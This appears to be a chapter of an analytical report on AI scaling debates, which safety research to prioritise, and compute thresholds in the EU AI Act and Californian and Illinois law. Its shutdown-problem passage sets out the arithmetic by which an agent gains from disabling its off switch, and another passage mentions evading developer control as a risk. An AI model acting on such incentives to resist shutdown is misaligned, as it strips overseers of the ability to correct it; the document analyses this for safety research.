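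Microsoft's tests include a mild case of a design that did better when measured in operations than in training time. When the team put experts in every layer, instead of alternating them with ordinary layers, one version had a multiplier of 1.03 measured in operations but 0.82 measured in training time, because the chips did about 20% fewer useful operations per second. Microsoft kept the alternating design. It usually compares designs by operations, because established designs often have years of code improvements that can make them look stronger than they are when compared by training time.

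Counting operations removes some of the bias against a new design, but it can't show whether better software or a new chip would close the gap in speed. Researchers should therefore report both the operation count and the measured speed.

Hooker's argument weakens the common inference that transformers must be the best design because they have beaten everything else, but it doesn't show that any particular rival is better. A defender of scale can also say that suiting the available hardware is an advantage, not just luck, since Sutton's lesson favours methods that can use the computation people have. That is a good reason for a company to train transformers this year, but a weaker one for the whole field, because someone has to show that a rival is worth building chips for before anyone will build them.

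### Safety research

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have to choose which systems to study. One of them, Paul Christiano, gave an influential answer in *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016). He considered the possibility that developers will build human-level AI from known methods, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

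Christiano thought it plausible that known methods would be enough to build AGI, and argued that work on aligning such systems deserved priority even though nobody could be sure of this. If known methods are enough, researchers already know roughly what the systems will look like and can test ideas on existing models, so they have no reason to wait. Building AGI also wouldn't necessarily teach anyone how to align it. The argument needs only a reasonable chance that known methods are enough, so a person can accept it and still expect the critics of scaling to be right.

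Anthropic went further in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) and defended studying the most capable models available. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods, such as having a model criticise answers according to written principles, work only with capable models. It also argued that researchers need to see how safety methods change with scale, and that if large models turn out to be dangerous, convincing evidence will probably have to come from studying them.

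A result from Reflection supports the point about scale. The company trained a separate model to teach Beam when to refuse a request. Enlarging that teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, with the same safety training, cut needless refusals by almost half. A researcher who had studied only the smaller teacher would have overestimated how much this kind of safety training reduces usefulness.

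However, someone has to build the large models first. Anthropic acknowledged that safety research of this kind could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, and it also has a commercial reason to want large models. Open models partly solve this problem. Outsiders can study a model such as Beam without training one that large themselves, but they can't study what only the leading laboratories have.

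There is also a case for theory, because results about today's models may not apply to their successors. In 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a programme of theoretical work to understand what a reliable, well-behaved agent would do in principle before asking how to build one. One of their examples was Claude Shannon's 1950 description of a procedure that would play perfect chess given unlimited computation, published long before any computer could play well.

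Part of the shutdown problem shows how a result can hold for any architecture. Suppose an agent values finishing its task at V and being switched off at zero. There is a probability p that people will try to switch it off, and disabling the switch costs it c. It gains from disabling the switch whenever

p × V > c

If V is 100, p is 10% and c is 5, the agent gains 10 on average and loses 5. This holds however the agent works inside, as long as it chooses whatever leads to the most value. But nobody knows how well this describes a trained network. A language model that imitates people may not pursue any fixed goal so consistently, and only experiments can show whether it does.

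LeCun's proposed machine fits the theory better than a chatbot, because it searches for actions that lead to highly rated states. Sutton's agent, which learns to earn reward, also fits it fairly well. If either man is right about where progress will come from, some work on language models will lose much of its value. Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions won't help if the system plans with vectors instead of words. Testing before release is less informative for a system that keeps learning afterwards. Methods for inferring people's preferences from their judgements should carry over better, since any system trained on rewards needs a source of rewards.

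If language models stall well short of human ability, Anthropic would lose more than others doing prosaic research, because its strategy also requires building the models. It would have added to the competition between laboratories in order to study systems that were not the most dangerous ones.

If scaling known methods soon leads to human-level systems, theorists may have correct results about ideal agents but no way to apply them to a network with a trillion parameters. Experiments also rarely correct their work, so a mistaken assumption can last for years. Their descriptions of what could go wrong would still help other researchers decide what to test for, and small groups can do theoretical work because it needs hardly any compute.

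If progress depends on architectures that nobody has invented yet, researchers probably have longer to prepare, though perhaps not much longer if Alexander is right that a successor would start where language models stopped. If known methods are enough, they have less time. So even someone who thinks the critics of scaling are probably right has good reason to want a large share of safety research done on the models that exist now.

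## What predictable scaling implies for policy

Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs. Governments can use the same regularity to choose which models to examine, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training it. The argument has four steps, and each can fail:

1. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable. This holds well within one training recipe but less well across recipes. With a gap in efficiency as large as the 41-fold one that Mertens and colleagues found, an efficient developer could match an inefficient one's 10^25 FLOP with about 2.4 × 10^23.
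2. More capable models are more likely to have dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. But these are particular abilities, which are harder to forecast than average scores.
3. Developers can estimate a run's compute in advance, and outsiders can check the estimate against the chips used. This gets harder as more of the compute goes into later training, or into answering questions after release.
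4. Only a few rich companies can afford that much compute, so a rule based on it spares everyone else. This becomes less true as chips get cheaper and methods improve.

The argument holds as long as the most dangerous models at any given time are among those that used the most compute, even if compute is not the main cause of progress.

### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. That threshold remains in the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can inspect models, restrict access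 to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count compute. They aren't binding, but the Commission will follow them in enforcement. A developer can use the 6ND rule or multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. In one example the Commission assumes Nvidia H100 chips at 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or about 23 days on 10,000 chips.

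A developer should make the estimate before the main pretraining run begins, notify the Commission within two weeks if the total will exceed the threshold, and otherwise keep track of the total. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards it.

California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

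Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that its revenue test applies only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, counts later training the same way California does. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first to require independent safety audits.

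| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Later training counts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a transparency report, report critical safety incidents | Similar to California |
| Extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on risk assessments | Similar to California, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |

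The laws differ in how they treat companies that modify someone else's model. California's law covers only developers who themselves use more than 10^26 operations on a model. In the EU, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what Reflection used to pretrain Beam.

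### What revenue adds

Revenue is easier to check than compute, and a better training method doesn't reduce it. A rule based on revenue alone would also work whichever side is right about scale, because it would cover a company that earned billions from a new architecture that needed little compute. But revenue doesn't measure what a particular model can do, and a company can build a dangerous model before it has any customers.

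If Sutskever's company, SSI, trained a model above 10^26 FLOP while earning less than $500 million a year, California would require transparency and incident reports but no published safety framework, and Illinois would not require an audit. A company earning $50 billion would have no duties under either law for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable it was. Using both compute and revenue tests keeps small companies' burdens low but subjects fewer models to the full requirements than either test would alone. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would also base duties on the developer's size, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

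Training cost is a worse second test because falling chip prices would exempt runs that were once covered. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models above 10^26 operations only if training cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to a California State Assembly analysis. On the Commission's assumptions about H100 chips, 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours. Once the price fell below $1.78 per chip-hour, a run of that size would have cost less than $100 million and the bill would not have covered it, even though more companies could have afforded one.

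### The case for a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but argue that it is currently the best way to decide which models deserve a closer look. Compute correlates with capability, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. Developers can't measure benchmark scores until there is a model to test, and they can lower those scores on purpose, whereas lowering training compute usually makes the model worse.

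They think a compute threshold should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results, rather than compute alone, should determine which safeguards a developer must adopt. The EU rules mostly work this way. Exceeding 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption, which a developer can contest, though its duties continue in the meantime. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The criteria, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, include parameter count, the size and quality of the training data, and the model's input and output types.

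California's law favours compute for similar reasons. Every year, a state department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability test would do badly on all three criteria.

### Hooker's case against thresholds

Hooker argues in a 2024 essay that compute thresholds in their current form are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. She says that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at a given scale. When she wrote, no released model met the 10^26 threshold in a US executive order that has since been revoked. She took this as a sign that policymakers were more concerned with hypothetical future models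 than with harm from existing ones.

Her examples of small models beating large ones weaken the case for a first filter less than they seem to. Llama-3 8B and Falcon 180B both fall below the EU threshold, and ranking such models wrongly does no harm if neither is dangerous. The errors that matter involve models near the threshold or at the frontier.

Some recent models are close to the threshold. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 used about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP for its main pretraining, and Beam used about 3.3 × 10^24 by the 6ND rule. Beam's reinforcement learning took about 1.7 times as many chip-hours as its pretraining. If the chips did equally useful work in both stages, Beam's total would be about 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, since reinforcement learning involves generating text, and chips usually do fewer useful operations per hour when doing that. But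 the Commission allows estimates to be off by 30%, so a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 could have used 1.2 × 10^25.

Hooker recommends thresholds that move with the field, such as a percentile of recent models' compute, combined with other measures of risk. A percentile would keep up with rising budgets. However, a developer couldn't know before training whether the rule would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors trained. A percentile would also always flag some models, even if none were dangerous, and release others from scrutiny just because newer models had overtaken them. Her proposal to combine compute with other measures is stronger, and the Commission's power to designate models already partly achieves this.

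### How better methods undermine a fixed threshold

Hooker is on firmest ground in objecting that the relationship between compute and capability changes. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability needs 2 × 10^26 FLOP today, and better methods cut the compute required to a third each year. After t years, it needs

2 × 10^26 / 3^t

| Years from now | Compute needed (FLOP) | Above California's threshold | Above the EU's threshold |
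|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

The compute needed to train the model falls below California's threshold after about eight months and below the EU's after about two years and nine months, although the model is just as dangerous. Published estimates of the yearly reduction vary widely. The compute needed would stay above the EU threshold for 4.3 years if it fell by a factor of 2 each year, and for 1.3 years if it fell by a factor of 10. If new methods reduce compute by a larger factor at larger compute budgets, as the MIT experiments suggest, developers with little compute will catch up more slowly than the table implies.

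A regulator who wanted to keep covering models of a given ability would have to cut the threshold to a third of its previous value each year. After three years, the EU's threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than Llama-3 8B used. But if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise with the largest compute budgets. If those grew fourfold a year, it would reach 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP after three years, more than 1,700 times the other threshold.

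Most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold.

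The Act's definitions support raising it, since capabilities count as high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level isn't fixed. But a model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become harmless when a better one comes out, though it may become somewhat less worrying if people have had time to build defences. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

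### Compute that the rules don't count

The EU's count includes the compute used to generate training text that the developer keeps private. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. When a smaller model is distilled from a parent model, the compute used to train the parent doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. Suppose a parent trained with 10^26 FLOP uses 200 billion parameters per token and writes a trillion tokens of private training text for a smaller model. Writing the text takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is the only part of the parent's compute that counts. The smaller model could gain much of the parent's ability and still fall far below the threshold.

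Test-time compute is a wider gap in rules based on training compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes between compute used to run a released model and compute a developer uses to run models during training. He argues that rapid growth in the first would undermine such rules, because a model could become much more capable after release without more training. The EU rules can cover some of the second, since they count compute used to generate private training text, but neither they nor California's law counts the compute used to answer users.

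GPT-6 Astra's score on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3 more than tripled between low and maximum reasoning effort, but a rule based on training compute treats both settings the same. A regulator who tested the model at low effort could conclude that it lacked an ability that a customer could get by raising the effort setting.

Cost limits the danger somewhat, because few people could afford very long reasoning on every task. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse, but nobody can monitor an open model in the same way once someone has copied it onto private chips. A better rule would require developers to test each model with as much reasoning and as many tools as a well-funded user could plausibly provide.

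New kinds of AI could also escape the definitions. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. LeCun's V-JEPA 2 generates none of these because it predicts vectors. A version that controlled robots could therefore fall outside the usual test however much compute it used. The Commission can, however, make an exception for a model with unusually general abilities. The rules work better for models that keep learning after release, because the Commission treats later versions as the same model and expects developers to keep tracking compute.

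### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. Someone who thinks capability depends mainly on compute has good reason to support these controls, but scaling laws also suggest that the controls have a limited effect.

On the capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built in 2025, they estimated that cutting training compute to a tenth lowers capability by 0.168 × ln 10 ≈ 0.39 points, while the frontier rises by 0.55 points a year. A country limited to a tenth of its rival's compute would therefore be about eight months behind, if its methods were equally good and its compute grew at the same rate. This figure could easily be off by several months, and the lag would be longer if the best new methods work better at scale.

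Eight months may make a difference if the leading country uses the time to prepare defences, but controls are unlikely to deny a rival an ability permanently.

The architecture-focused view gives less reason to expect even that lead to last. A rival with fewer chips could find a better design, and a government can't stop ideas from crossing its borders. But finding a new method often takes many failed experiments, so having fewer chips would slow the search too. Controls could even encourage a different kind of AI if they led a country to build its own chips for architectures other than transformers. Hooker's account of how hardware shapes research makes this plausible, but doesn't establish whether the resulting AI would work well.

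Test-time compute gives export controls a purpose that doesn't depend on this dispute. A country can copy an open model for almost nothing, but it needs chips to run millions of copies or to let each one reason for a long time. Controls can therefore limit how much a country uses AI, even if they don't stop it from obtaining a capable model.

### Forecasts for planning

Governments also need forecasts to decide how many inspectors to hire and how soon to prepare for new risks. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. An agency can use those numbers to estimate how many reports it will receive, but not how many of the models will be dangerous. Compute forecasts can also be wrong. For example, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than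 GPT-4.5.

To estimate what the best model will score in a year, a planner can extend the trend in scores by release date. In most of the tests by Pimpale and colleagues, release date predicted the scores of frontier models better than compute did. But the trend assumes that budgets will keep growing and methods will keep improving as before, so it can't show what would happen if a government changed one of them, for instance by restricting chips.

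A planner needs separate estimates of the effects of compute and methods on AI progress. Based on estimates by Ho, Denain and colleagues, progress would fall to about 54% of its current rate if training budgets stopped growing. It would probably fall further if laboratories also had less compute for experiments. But the share of progress due to methods is very uncertain, so a planner should prepare for a wide range of outcomes rather than for the central estimate.

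Forecasts can also have legal effects. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold can argue that the model won't match the most advanced ones, and the Commission accepts benchmark results forecast from scaling analyses as evidence. If the developer has a well-tested ladder, such a forecast may be accurate to within a few points.

But the developer has an incentive to choose benchmarks that make its model look weak, or to forecast scores before the later training that will improve them. The Commission places the burden of proof on the developer and asks for details of the architecture, data, training techniques and expected use of tools. It should also ask for the finished model's scores and compare them with the forecast. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the developer has to notify it again.

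### From average scores to dangerous abilities

Even a perfect forecast of an average score could miss the ability that matters for policy. Suppose a test has 1,000 science questions, 10 of which concern the steps needed to make a virus more dangerous. If an old model answers none of those 10 correctly and a new model answers all of them, that improvement adds one percentage point to the average, which is less than the typical error in the Apple team's forecasts.

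A forecaster could track the 10 questions separately, but results on so few questions are hard to predict. Giving small models hints from worked solutions might help, but here those solutions would themselves be dangerous. Danger also depends on whether a model can use tools to complete a whole project of many steps, and on how much it adds to what a person could find elsewhere.

Developers' safety frameworks therefore define their thresholds by what a model can do. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify models capable of posing a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help make weapons, commit cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade their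 developers' control. The amount of compute used to train a model does not show which of these things it can do, or whether its safeguards will hold.

Direct tests have weaknesses too. A laboratory can't test a model before training it, and testers can miss an ability if they use poor prompts or too little test-time compute. A developer therefore still needs a rule for when to test. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy based this rule partly on effective compute. It called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer that never increased its budget would reach the fourfold threshold in about 15 months.
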